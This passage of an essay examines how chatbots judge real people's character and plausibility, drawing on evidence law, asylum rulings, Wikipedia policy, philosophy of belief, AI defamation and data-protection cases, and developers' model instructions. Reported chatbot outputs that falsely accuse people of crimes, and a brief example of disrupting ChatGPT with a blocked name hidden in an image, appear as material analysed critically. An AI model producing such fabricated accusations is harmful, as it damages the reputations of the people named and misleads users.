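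An old conviction can also be weaker evidence than it looks because of how people become suspects. Suppose 60% of the people who commit a certain kind of burglary have a record, compared with 10% of innocent people. A record then has a likelihood ratio of 6. But if detectives start with known burglars, perhaps 40% of the innocent people they arrest will also have a record, and the ratio falls to 1.5. A jury that gives the record full weight counts it twice, because the detectives already used it to choose the suspect.

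Jackson acknowledged that the law of reputation was odd. At the time, a character witness couldn't describe what the defendant had done or give a personal opinion of him, and could only report what other people said. The evidence concerned "not the man that he is, but the name that he has". Rule 405 now also allows opinions. The committee that drafted it quoted John Henry Wigmore, a leading authority on evidence, who called reputation "the secondhand, irresponsible product of multiplied guesses and gossip".

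Much of what a language model learns about a person is reputation in this sense. Jackson quoted an older opinion that valued reputation because it sums up years of small incidents that nobody could list in court. But that argument depends on people seeing one another every day, as neighbours do, and most people who write about a senator have never met her. Jackson also pointed out that a false arrest can damage a reputation, and that even an acquittal may not repair it.

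He wrote in his opinion that courts accepted testimony that a witness had "heard nothing against" a defendant as evidence of good character, but only if the witness knew the defendant's surroundings well enough to have heard any bad rumours. A chatbot meets this condition fairly well for a national politician, but its finding nothing bad about a shopkeeper tells us almost nothing, because nobody would have written the rumours down.

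Justice Wiley Rutledge dissented over the question about the arrest, but he defended the ban on prosecutors being the first to raise a defendant's bad character. He wrote that American law punishes people for specific acts defined in advance as crimes, not for being bad people. That reason would hold even if jurors weighed character perfectly.

### What changed in England in 2003

English courts once restricted evidence of bad character in much the same way. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 replaced the old rules with seven "gateways" through which such evidence can reach a jury. One covers evidence relevant to an important matter in dispute between the prosecution and the defence. Such matters can include whether the defendant has a propensity to commit offences of the kind charged, so the Act can allow the inference that Rule 404 prohibits.

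The judge must keep the evidence out if it would make the trial too unfair. In *R v Hanson* (2005), the appeal judges told trial judges to ask whether old convictions show a propensity to commit the kind of crime charged, whether that propensity makes guilt more likely, and whether it would be just to use the convictions. They set no minimum number of convictions, but said that a single one would often not be enough unless it showed unusual behaviour, such as setting fires. They also warned prosecutors against using a defendant's record to strengthen a weak case, and said that juries should not convict mainly because of that record.

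An English prosecutor could therefore ask the judge to let the jury hear that Nora had stolen before, as evidence that she tends to steal. The judge might well refuse because there was only one earlier theft, but the homemade tool would strengthen the request. The two systems differ on whether judges can control the risk of overpersuasion case by case. That is partly a factual question, and the answer may not be the same for a jury and a language model.

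### Implausible to whom?

Asylum judges often have to consider plausibility because the only direct evidence may be the applicant's own account. They usually know nothing about the applicant beforehand, so their expectations come from what they know about the world. The Court of Appeal's *HK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2006) shows how those expectations can mislead them.

HK, a young Temne man from Sierra Leone, said that men from another people, the Mende, had seized him because of his father's political past, taken him into the bush and begun to initiate him by force into a secret society, the Wunde. He said a stranger had then loosened his bonds and let him escape. The tribunal didn't believe him. It doubted that the men would have recognised him by his surname, saw no reason for the society to initiate an outsider, and thought he had escaped too easily.

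Lord Justice Neuberger found most of the tribunal's eight reasons weak. For example, the tribunal had rejected HK's claim that his surname was unusual without any evidence about surnames in Sierra Leone. The point about the escape was more reasonable, but Neuberger thought that a captor might take pity on a prisoner, which would be lucky but not absurd. He warned that inherent probability, which helps in many domestic cases, can be dangerous to rely on in asylum cases, because much of the evidence concerns societies that the judges don't know, and people often flee countries where ordinary life has broken down. He also cited a Scottish judge, Lord Brodie, who had said that calling an account "not credible" only states a conclusion, and that the reasons for it must be inferences from evidence, not guesses.

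Neuberger objected to judgements of plausibility by people who lacked the relevant knowledge, but he gave weight to a report by Melissa Leach, a professor who had done two years of fieldwork in Sierra Leone. She considered HK's story plausible and recognised details that might strike an English reader as far-fetched, such as three leaves left on a path as a sign.

The judges discussed an obvious drawback of this approach. Lord Justice Chadwick remarked during the hearing that if HK won, people might conclude that the stranger a story was, the harder it would be to reject. Neuberger accepted that the same difficulties could help a dishonest applicant. He found only that this tribunal's reasons didn't justify its conclusion, not that HK was telling the truth or that no tribunal could reasonably disbelieve him.

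A chatbot could make the same mistake as the tribunal, because its training text covers some countries far more thoroughly than others. Events that are rare in that text may be common where the applicant lived. But that text may also include anthropologists' work about Sierra Leone, which the tribunal members had probably never read. A chatbot could do better than they did if it used that work instead of its general sense of how people behave.

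### Wikipedia's red flag

Wikipedia's volunteers can't question witnesses, and most of them aren't experts on the people they write about. The spring 2024 version of Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires multiple high-quality sources for any exceptional claim. The "red flags" that should make editors more careful include a report of a statement that "seems out of character or against an interest they had previously defended", an important claim that several mainstream outlets haven't covered, and a disputed claim supported only by people with a conflict of interest.

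A footnote traces the idea to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Carl Sagan later made the principle famous as "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence."

Rule 404 bars the inference from character, while Wikipedia's policy uses it only to set how much evidence an editor should look for. This is consistent with the odds formula. Suppose an editor wants to be 95% sure that a quotation is authentic (odds of 19 to 1). In the example of the careless forgers, an out-of-character quotation started with a 17% probability of being authentic, and an in-character one with 52%. A newspaper report with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise the in-character quotation to about 96%, which is enough, but the out-of-character one only to 80%. A second, independent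 report of equal strength would raise that to about 99%.

The policy also guards against forgeries that fit the speaker's character, because it requires every quotation to cite a reliable source, whether or not the quotation seems odd. The invented remark in which Pauline Hanson called the Australian prime minister a coward would have seemed in character, but an editor would still have had to find a source for it. A chatbot that searched for sources only when a claim seemed out of character would lack this protection.

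The historians' criterion of embarrassment works only for reports from the person's own side. It doesn't contradict the flag about statements against someone's interest, because anyone can add a quotation to Wikipedia. American courts make a related allowance for statements against the speaker's interest, on the theory that people rarely say such things unless they believe them. That makes a statement more credible once a court knows who made it, but it doesn't help show who made it.

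When Wikipedia editors can't find good enough sources for a claim, they leave it out, and the policy tells them to remove poorly sourced, contentious material about living people immediately. Articles will therefore sometimes lack true but surprising reports for a while. This is a much smaller error than ChatGPT's "That didn't happen" about Nicolás Maduro, because readers of an incomplete article haven't been told that something true is false.

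### Can a belief wrong someone?

Courts and Wikipedia regulate what people may hear or publish, but jurors can still think what they like about Nora. Some philosophers think a belief about her can itself wrong her. Rima Basu's *Can Beliefs Wrong?* (2018) starts from the observation that people care what others think of them. When someone we love believes the worst of us, it seems natural to demand an apology for the belief as well as for anything they did because of it.

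Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, give an example very close to a plausibility judgement. A man with a long history of alcohol problems has been sober for eight months. At a reception he refuses every drink, but another guest spills wine on his sleeve. When he gets home, his wife smells it, and he can see that she thinks he has started drinking again. The smell and his record give her good evidence, but Basu and Schroeder think she still wrongs him. They call this doxastic wronging, from the Greek word for belief, and say the wrong lies in what she believes about him, not only in what follows from it.

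Basu's *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* describes a diner who mistakes a stranger, another guest, for a waiter and asks why his water hasn't come. If nearly all the staff and very few of the guests shared the stranger's skin colour, the statistics would support the diner's belief, but the stranger could still reasonably resent it.

Basu's *A Tale of Two Doctrines* (2021) separates doxastic wronging, the view that beliefs can wrong people, from moral encroachment. Under moral encroachment, a belief that could seriously harm or insult someone needs more evidence to be justified than a harmless one. A person can accept either view without the other. In the odds formula, moral encroachment raises the threshold for belief and leaves the prior and the likelihood ratio unchanged. From even odds, a belief that needs 95% requires evidence with a ratio of 19, and one that needs 99% requires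 a ratio of 99.

David Enoch and Levi Spectre disagree with Basu in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*. People who break a moral duty to someone typically owe that person an apology, but someone who breaks a rule of reasoning usually has nobody to apologise to. Osborne argues in *What do we epistemically owe to each other?* that we can explain what people owe one another without asking anyone to believe against the evidence. On a view like this, the wife could think her husband had probably been drinking and still owe it to him to ask before she treated it as settled.

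The critics seem right that the wife shouldn't adjust her estimate of the probability to spare her husband's feelings. If she did, she might miss a real relapse when he needed help. But Basu's examples identify something accuracy alone leaves out. The husband has spent eight months trying to become someone his record no longer describes, and his wife still treats that record as the best guide to him.

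### What still applies when the judge is a model

A chatbot's verdict is something it tells a user, which makes much of the dispute about belief unnecessary. Enoch and Spectre can accept that moral stakes affect what people should say, even if they don't affect what people should believe. Both sides can agree that a chatbot needs stronger evidence to say that a politician took a bribe than to say that she attended a dinner. They can also agree that it shouldn't misreport the probability, since moral encroachment in its most plausible form applies to outright belief and doesn't change the probability.

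High stakes aren't always a reason to favour the accused, however. If a woman says that a politician assaulted her, replying that he would never do such a thing implies that she is lying or mistaken. In HK's case, the dangerous error was disbelief, which is partly why the standard of proof was low. A chatbot that demanded extra evidence only for accusations would regularly favour people with good reputations over those who accuse them.

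Jackson's argument about overpersuasion applies to a model only if the model gives character too much weight, which researchers can measure. The experiments that changed the stated author of a text suggest that some models do react too strongly to names, though none tested verdicts on whether a named person had committed an act. Even if a model weighed a person's record perfectly, a user who read about that record in its answer might give it far too much weight, as a juror would. Jackson doubted that juries could follow an instruction to consider such evidence for only one purpose, and a disclaimer under a chatbot's answer may work no better.

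Neuberger's warning applies almost unchanged, because it concerns what the judge knows about other societies and not who the judge is.

Rutledge's argument rests on the principle that governments should punish only specific acts. That principle doesn't directly restrict a chatbot, which can't imprison anyone, but it becomes relevant if police or immigration officials rely on the chatbot's verdict. The mercy rule also loses its purpose outside a criminal trial. A chatbot that considered only favourable evidence about character would mostly help famous people, who have press offices to supply it.

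Doxastic wronging is the hardest of these ideas to apply to a machine. *How can beliefs wrong* (2020) explains the wrong as a failure of mutual answerability between people who reason together. A husband, for example, can ask his wife to explain herself, and she owes him an answer. A chatbot has no such relationship with a neighbour a user asks about. Barrow (2022), in *Moral Zombies*, summarises the philosopher Carissa Véliz's view that we don't treat algorithms as moral agents because they aren't sentient. For example, when a Google image-recognition system produced racist results, people blamed the company.

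Other philosophers think that something like doxastic wronging can still occur. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The summary suggests that, in addition to any statistical bias, the predictions could wrong defendants in a way at least analogous to wronging them by belief. The analogy is easier to accept if the people involved are responsible for the wrong. Developers choose to let a chatbot describe private individuals, and a user who asks whether a neighbour seems the type to drink and drive may come to believe that the neighbour is.

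Unfair surprise, which Jackson mentioned only briefly, is probably a bigger problem with chatbots than in court. At trial, Nora would know the charge, get written notice of evidence about her other acts, and have a lawyer to dispute it. When a chatbot judges someone in a private conversation, that person has none of these protections and may learn of the judgment only when an employer or a neighbour repeats it.

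## Defamation suits and data-protection complaints over AI statements about people

People who find out what a chatbot has told others about them can sue the company behind it for defamation, and in Europe they can also complain to a data-protection regulator. Few have done either so far. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* counts nine AI libel suits that Americans had filed by June 2026. yam News' *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese article, followed five disputes in the US and Australia up to 15 November and found that no court had ordered a company to pay damages in any of them.

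The best-known disputes are about facts that an AI system allegedly made up, such as a conviction or a lawsuit. A plausibility judgement is about what someone would do, but the same defamation and data-protection rules determine how much a company risks by letting a chatbot make one.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck is an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. He says he found in December 2023 that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist and, when asked, argued for his execution. He complained on X and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she told him she had been unable to help and had resigned.

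His lawsuit concerns 22 later statements that Google's AI tools allegedly produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims that:

- several women had accused him of sexual assault
- he had sexually assaulted a minor
- he had abused an ex-wife, who does not exist
- he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021
- he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment

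Starbuck says all of this was invented, including the sources the tools cited, and Google doesn't contend that any of it is true. He had written to Google on 31 July and 12 August, and the first of the 22 statements appeared two days after the second letter.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused Google's request to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Neither side had yet had to produce evidence. At that stage, a Delaware judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether he could possibly win, a test that is easier to meet than the federal courts' "plausibility" standard.

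Starbuck still had to allege that somebody else had received the statements. He described two people who had approached him about statements they had received from Google's tools, and Adams accepted this although Starbuck hadn't named them. His fear of attacks on himself and his family was enough for now to meet the harm requirement. As a public figure, he must also eventually prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

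Adams left most of the dispute open. She didn't decide whether the statements are false, what warnings users saw, or who at Google was responsible for the outputs, although Starbuck will have to prove that those people acted with actual malice. She also didn't decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google conceded that it can for this motion only. The ruling doesn't discuss Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 doesn't cover text that an AI system generates.

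The case was still going on in mid-November, according to yam News. Starbuck had settled a similar suit against Meta in August 2025 and agreed to advise the company on political bias and invented answers.

### A chatbot's confession as evidence

Starbuck's most unusual evidence came from the chatbot. He says it "admitted" to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and that it put the number of users who had received false statements about him at 2,843,917. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he otherwise described as routinely wrong, and suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the admission. Without evidence, Adams wouldn't rule out that the system could examine its own design and had reported it accurately.

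That may well be a correct application of Delaware's rules, but the confession is very weak evidence. A chatbot writes about itself much as it writes about anything else, by continuing the conversation based on its training. It wouldn't normally have access to records of what other users saw, let alone to its developer's motives. A language model can produce a seven-digit number as easily as a round one, so the number's apparent precision doesn't show that it came from such a record.

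If an angry user could get a confession of bias from 50% of the chatbots that companies had secretly rigged and from 45% of the rest, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1. A confession would then raise a 1% probability that a chatbot was rigged to about 1.1%. A person's confession can be more credible because it goes against their interest, but a chatbot loses nothing by confessing. Google's logs and internal messages would be far better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

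His letters give him a stronger argument. In The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the law professor Eugene Volokh noted that the malice must be Google's and not the AI's, and that continuing to publish after learning of the falsehoods might be enough. But Adams hadn't seen the letters and accepted only that they might have listed the same claims. If an AI tool invents a new crime every week, people at Google can know that it keeps inventing crimes about this man, even though they can't know beforehand that next week's accusation will be false. The Delaware court has not yet had to decide whether that amounts to recklessness, a question that will matter to many other people.

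### James Keene's two criminal records

James Keene has been to prison. He says in his memoir that he was serving ten years for drug dealing when the FBI offered him his freedom if he would befriend Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and get him to talk. Apple TV dramatised the story in *Black Bird*.

Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes Keene's allegations about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. He alleges that in May 2025 they stated that he was serving life without parole, and later that this was for murdering three women. One cited Wikipedia, but Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. In June 2026, another stated that he was in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. Another man, Hall, has been serving a life sentence there for a kidnapping, so Google's system had probably attributed Hall's sentence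 to Keene.

ChatGPT described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had reported a bribery scandal, as one of the people convicted and jailed for it. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described the German court reporter Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. Whistleblowers, witnesses, victims and reporters all appear in text about crimes that other people committed. If a model's prior about a person comes largely from the words near their name, the model could judge these people more likely to be criminals because they helped to expose crime.

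In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let part of Keene's case proceed. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, so Keene must prove actual malice too. Google had argued that its Overviews weren't statements of fact, partly because of a notice that AI "may include mistakes". Durkin found that the parties disputed whether the notice had appeared.

In an amended complaint filed on 14 October, Keene says that Google privately apologised in 2025 and blamed an unknown error, but that its Overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July 2026 and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. He denies ever selling guns or being a kingpin. Google had not responded when Bot Mutiny reported on the filing the next day.

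The later statements would be harder to catch than the ones about murders, because they exaggerate something Keene did. A system that checked only whether a claim was plausible for him would probably miss them.

### Why Mark Walters lost

In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington state's attorney general. He asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money as its chief financial officer. The complaint made no such accusation, and Walters had never held that job. He sued OpenAI.

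The Georgia court at first let the case go ahead without explaining why, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. After the parties had exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. She gave three independent reasons:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl himself hadn't believed it.
- **Fault.** Walters couldn't show that OpenAI had been negligent, let alone that it had acted with actual malice.
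- **Damages.** He couldn't show any harm for which the law would compensate him.

Warnings were central to the first reason. Cason wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl about inaccuracies, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). One notice, which OpenAI quoted in a court filing, appeared directly below the box where he typed: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

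Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, attributes the win on fault to the company's efforts to reduce invented answers and to warn users about them. Walters had argued that OpenAI was reckless because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it made things up. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. By mid-November 2026, yam News had found no report of an appeal.

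The decision protects companies less than it may seem to. Riehl, a reporter, could check the answer and did, but a neighbour or employer may believe it without checking. In Delaware, Adams declined to follow the decision, partly because the Georgia court had ruled after seeing evidence of what Riehl was shown. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that the recipient believed the statement. And Starbuck says he had warned Google before the statements appeared.

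### "She did it", "she probably did it" and "it would be like her"

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Nora, the invented bookkeeper whom prosecutors accuse of taking $5,000 from a charity's safe. Suppose also that she is innocent this time. The chatbot could give any of these answers:

| Answer | What a reader may take it to mean | Could a court find it false? |
|---|---|---|
| "She did it" | Nora took the money | Yes |
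| "She probably did it" | There is evidence against Nora | Often, if readers would assume that the chatbot knows something they don't |
| "It would be like her" | Nora has a dishonest character, and perhaps a history | Only if it implies a false fact, such as an earlier theft that never happened |

The leading American case on the last two is *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990). After a fight at a school wrestling match in Ohio, a newspaper columnist wrote that the home team's coach, Michael Milkovich, had lied under oath about it. The newspaper argued that this was opinion, but the Supreme Court refused to create a separate protection for opinions. It reasoned that a writer who calls someone a liar implies knowledge of facts that justify the word, and that adding "in my opinion" doesn't remove the implication. The test is whether a reasonable reader would understand the statement to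 assert or imply something that evidence could prove false. An accusation of perjury meets this test, while a remark that a mayor shows his ignorance by admiring Marx does not.

Lower courts generally protect writers who state the true facts behind an opinion, since readers can then judge it for themselves. An American court would therefore probably protect "She stole from another employer three years ago, so it would be like her" if the earlier theft is real, even though that theft is poor evidence that she opened this employer's safe.

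If a chatbot doesn't explain its answer, readers may suppose that there is something they haven't heard. They have more reason to suppose this than if a neighbour had given the answer, because the chatbot has learned from far more text than they could ever read. But an explanation makes matters worse if the chatbot invents it, as Starbuck says Google's tools invented their sources.

A company whose chatbot adds "probably" to an accusation gets less legal protection than it might hope, because a reader who learns that Nora probably stole the money will treat her much like a thief. A percentage raises a harder question, which none of these cases has settled. If a chatbot puts the chance that she did it at 70%, the company could argue that the number is an honest estimate, which can't be false in the way an accusation can. Nora could reply that a figure implies that someone has measured something.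 Her reading seems better, because nobody has measured anything for most verdicts about real people.

An AI judgement in one person's favour can defame someone else. Saying "he would never do that" can imply that his accuser is lying, and Milkovich sued over an accusation of lying.

### Improbable stories and ruined reputations

Defamation law also involves judging plausibility. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a political candidate in Louisiana had read out accusations against a deputy sheriff on television without checking them. The Supreme Court decided that recklessness requires the speaker to have had serious doubts about whether the story was true, and that failing to investigate isn't enough.

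The Court added that speakers can't always avoid liability by saying they believed what they said. A jury may infer recklessness if a story is made up, rests entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call, or is so inherently improbable that only a reckless person would have spread it. Adams also listed fabrication and improbability as circumstantial evidence.

This test uses a story's improbability to judge the publisher, not the person in the story. It is hard to apply to chatbots because normally nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does, so a jury has nobody whose doubts it could infer. The test also gives less protection to people with bad records. A false report that a bishop sold guns ought to make an editor suspicious, but the same report about a former drug dealer might not.

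Under the libel-proof plaintiff doctrine, a court can reject a claim because the person's reputation is already so bad that the false statement couldn't make it meaningfully worse. In *Cardillo v. Doubleday* (1975), a federal appeals court applied the doctrine to a habitual criminal serving a long sentence, who had sued over a book that accused him of further crimes. Some courts have also rejected claims when a false statement adds little to the harm done by true statements in the same publication.

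Antonin Scalia, then an appeal judge, attacked the doctrine in *Liberty Lobby v. Anderson* (1984). He wrote that Benedict Arnold, the American general who defected to the British, was a traitor, but that this doesn't make him a shoplifter, and people shouldn't be free to call him a shoplifter when they know it is false. In 1991, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't require courts to consider whether a falsehood added any harm, so states can decide for themselves whether their courts should.

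Google didn't raise the doctrine in its Delaware motion, and it would suit Keene's case better than Starbuck's. A lawyer could argue that the word "kingpin" barely harms Keene's reputation, since he has written a memoir about selling drugs. But Scalia's objection seems right here, because Keene's reputation now depends partly on having left that life, and a claim that he also sold guns can damage it.

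If AI systems repeat false accusations about someone for long enough, a company could also use the doctrine to argue that the person's reputation is already ruined, so another false one does no harm. Courts that keep the doctrine should at least disregard any damage that AI answers have done.

### ChatGPT and Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). These claims were false, but the answer also included real details of his life. The invented prison term was realistic too, since 21 years is the normal maximum in Norway. In a statement quoted by Dawn, Holmen said, "Some think that 'there is no smoke without fire'."

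A sensible prior probability would have helped him. Norway has roughly two million adult men. Even if 20 of them had murdered two of their own children, the probability that a man about whom nothing else was known had done so would be 1 in 100,000. If the system had compared its draft answer with that figure, it would have had an excellent reason to look for a source before accusing him. The same check would have helped Keene much less.

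Holmen would have had difficulty suing for defamation, because he had asked the question himself and may have been the only person who read the answer. European data-protection law doesn't require a second reader. On 20 March 2025, noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed its *Complaint* (2025) with Norway's regulator on his behalf. It relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which personal data must be accurate and companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model. A breach of the GDPR can bring a fine of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

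By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had begun searching the web when users asked about people, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the system.

noyb's case log still listed the complaint as pending around November 2026, one year and eight months after noyb filed it. The last entry, from 30 June 2025, shows that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority.

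### When a prediction is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which includes opinions. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam script were the trainee's personal data because they assessed his performance. "It would be like her" is an assessment of Nora, so it is very probably her personal data too.

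Such a verdict is probably also profiling, which Article 4(4) defines as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone. Its examples include analysing or predicting a person's reliability or behaviour. Profiling is legal if the company has a valid basis. If that basis is the company's "legitimate interests", Article 21 allows the person to object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

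Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A chatbot's answer to a curious neighbour isn't normally such a decision. But in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing an automated credit score can itself be the decision if lenders rely on it heavily. If an employer turned applicants away because a chatbot rated them as dishonest, producing that rating might also count as a decision. AI judgments about crimes face a further obstacle because Article 10 strictly limits who may process data about criminal convictions and offences.

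The accuracy rule is much harder to apply to a prediction than to the story about Holmen. European regulators' 2018 guidelines on profiling give the example of a doctor's computer system that places a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. If the patient never develops it, the profile wasn't necessarily inaccurate, because it stated only a risk. Under the guidelines, the patient still has the right to correct both the profile and the data behind it, and can add a statement of his own.

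By the same reasoning, Nora's innocence wouldn't prove that "it would be like her" was inaccurate. She would have to challenge the basis for that statement, for example by showing that the model had confused her with another Nora or had relied on a conviction that a court later overturned.

OpenAI might argue, more radically, that a false answer from ChatGPT is accurate data because it correctly records what the model predicted. It could cite *Nowak*, where the Court of Justice said that wrong exam answers aren't inaccurate data, since they correctly record how much the candidate knew. But OpenAI's argument would also excuse the story about Holmen. Accuracy depends on what the data is for, and people who ask ChatGPT about a man want to learn about him rather than about what the model predicts.

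Articles 16 and 17 of the GDPR give people rights to have inaccurate data corrected and, in some circumstances, to have data erased. Those rights are easy to picture for a database, which keeps Nora's record in one place, but a model generates a verdict about her when somebody asks instead of storing one, and the next verdict may differ. Regulators don't fully agree on whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that it doesn't, while the European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that the answer depends on the model. The right to erasure also doesn't apply where processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information.

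In practice, Nora could probably get a company to suppress particular answers. It would be much harder to get the company to remove whatever in the model makes her seem like a thief, because nobody can point to where that is recorded.

### Warnings, corrections and blocked names

Warnings helped OpenAI defeat Walters's defamation suit, but they may not satisfy the GDPR. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* reports a noyb lawyer's argument that a company can't spread false information and then add a small notice saying it may be untrue. In May 2024, a task force of European regulators had similarly considered such notices useful for preventing misunderstandings but not enough to meet the GDPR's accuracy rule.

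A general warning also gives users very little information. A notice that appears under every answer is as likely to accompany a true answer as a false one, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Putting "I found no source for this" under only the unsupported answers would be much more informative, if the system could identify them.

Correcting an answer helps the person more, but first someone has to notice the error. OpenAI accepts requests to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers. It asks for proof of identity, decides each case separately and doesn't promise to agree, according to yam News. Corrections may also not last. Keene says false statements continued for more than a year after Google apologised.

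A German court imposed a stronger remedy in 2026. When someone searched for a Munich publishing company's name with the German word for a fraud scheme, Google's AI Overview linked the publisher to dubious practices. The warning notice behind the claim concerned a different company (UTS, 2026). Google argued that it was only passing on what others had published, but the court ordered it to stop. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that each violation could cost Google up to €250,000.

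The plaintiffs in that case were companies, but the search shows how a user's suspicion can prompt an accusation. The same could easily happen when someone asks whether a named person would commit fraud. An injunction against a specific false statement also wouldn't necessarily cover a vaguer judgment of the same person's character.

Blocking a name is a crude remedy. noyb's earlier case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, concerned inaccurate data and the lack of access to it. noyb said then that OpenAI could not correct a public figure's date of birth and could only block information about him more generally.

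At the end of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it tried to write "David Mayer". Some suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family, had asked for the block. Others thought it might involve David Mayer, a theatre historian who had faced problems for years because a wanted militant had used his name as an alias. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it soon fixed the problem.

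Several other names caused the same error, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. OpenAI hadn't published a list or explained each case, but it had apparently blocked some of the names to prevent more false statements.

A block of this kind affects everyone who shares the name. ChatGPT couldn't help a David Mayer with a job application, or help a teacher who had a David Mayer on the class list. The block also gave strangers a way to interfere with ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that an image containing the name in barely legible print could interrupt a conversation.

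Blocking a person's name may also harm the person it is meant to protect. Hood had dropped his threatened lawsuit, mainly because of the cost, and newer versions of ChatGPT described him correctly, but an older version returned only an error when users asked about him. The error prevented that version from calling him a criminal, but also from telling users that he had helped to expose the scandal. A filter that stopped only sentences linking his name to a conviction would do less damage, though a crude one would also stop ChatGPT from writing that no court had ever convicted him.

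## What models should be trained to do, and how to test it

Developers can prevent some of these errors before anyone has to sue or complain, through the instructions they write for their models and the answers they reward in training. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of their instructions, parts of which apply to judgements about real people.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

A system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the prompt dated 1 September 2026 for Claude's website and phone apps. It puts the model's knowledge cutoff at the end of June 2026 and tells Claude neither to confirm nor to deny later events that it can't verify without a search. If a user asks who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, warn that it may be out of date and suggest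 searching the web.

A chatbot that followed this rule wouldn't have told users that the capture of Nicolás Maduro never happened. It would have needed to search before confirming the capture, though, and users of Claude's apps can turn search off.

The rule also depends on the date of the event. Suppose a post in December 2026 claims that a senator told a racist joke at a dinner in 2019. Here, more general instructions apply, under which Claude should point out facts it can't verify and admit ignorance when it has no real basis for an answer. But a model trained on thousands of pages about the senator may seem to have a basis, and the prompt doesn't specify whether her general record counts as one.

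Anthropic also instructs Claude not to speculate about other people's motives "unless specifically asked", on the grounds that Claude relies on the user's account and can't check it. But that exception covers most of the difficult requests, such as when a user asks whether a neighbour seems the type to drink and drive. The instruction also covers only motives and mental states, and a model can predict that a politician would take a bribe without mentioning either.

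Claude also shouldn't use a name that the user hasn't given, such as one worked out from an email address, because a name it supplies is "a claim about who someone is". Anthropic presumably means the names of users and the people behind online accounts, since a literal reading would stop Claude from naming the president of France. But the same reasoning applies to Claude naming Serj Tankian as a critic of Armenia's prime minister, which was a claim about a real man that the reporters couldn't confirm.

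### What OpenAI tells GPT

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Every rule in it has a level of authority. In the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the privacy rule has the highest level, so neither users nor the companies that build on the model can override it. Models must refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is online. They can give information about public figures that is generally public and unlikely to do harm. For example, a model may look up a mayor's office phone number but not her personal one.

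That rule works well for facts in a directory. Its meaning is less clear for a verdict that someone is probably dishonest, which doesn't exist until the model generates it.

The 2025 rule on expressing uncertainty has the lowest level of authority, so the context of a request can override it even if the user doesn't ask for that. A user who demands a yes-or-no answer about an alleged bribe might therefore get one. Anthropic's prompt is better on this point because it lets Claude decline to give a one-word answer about a contested figure.

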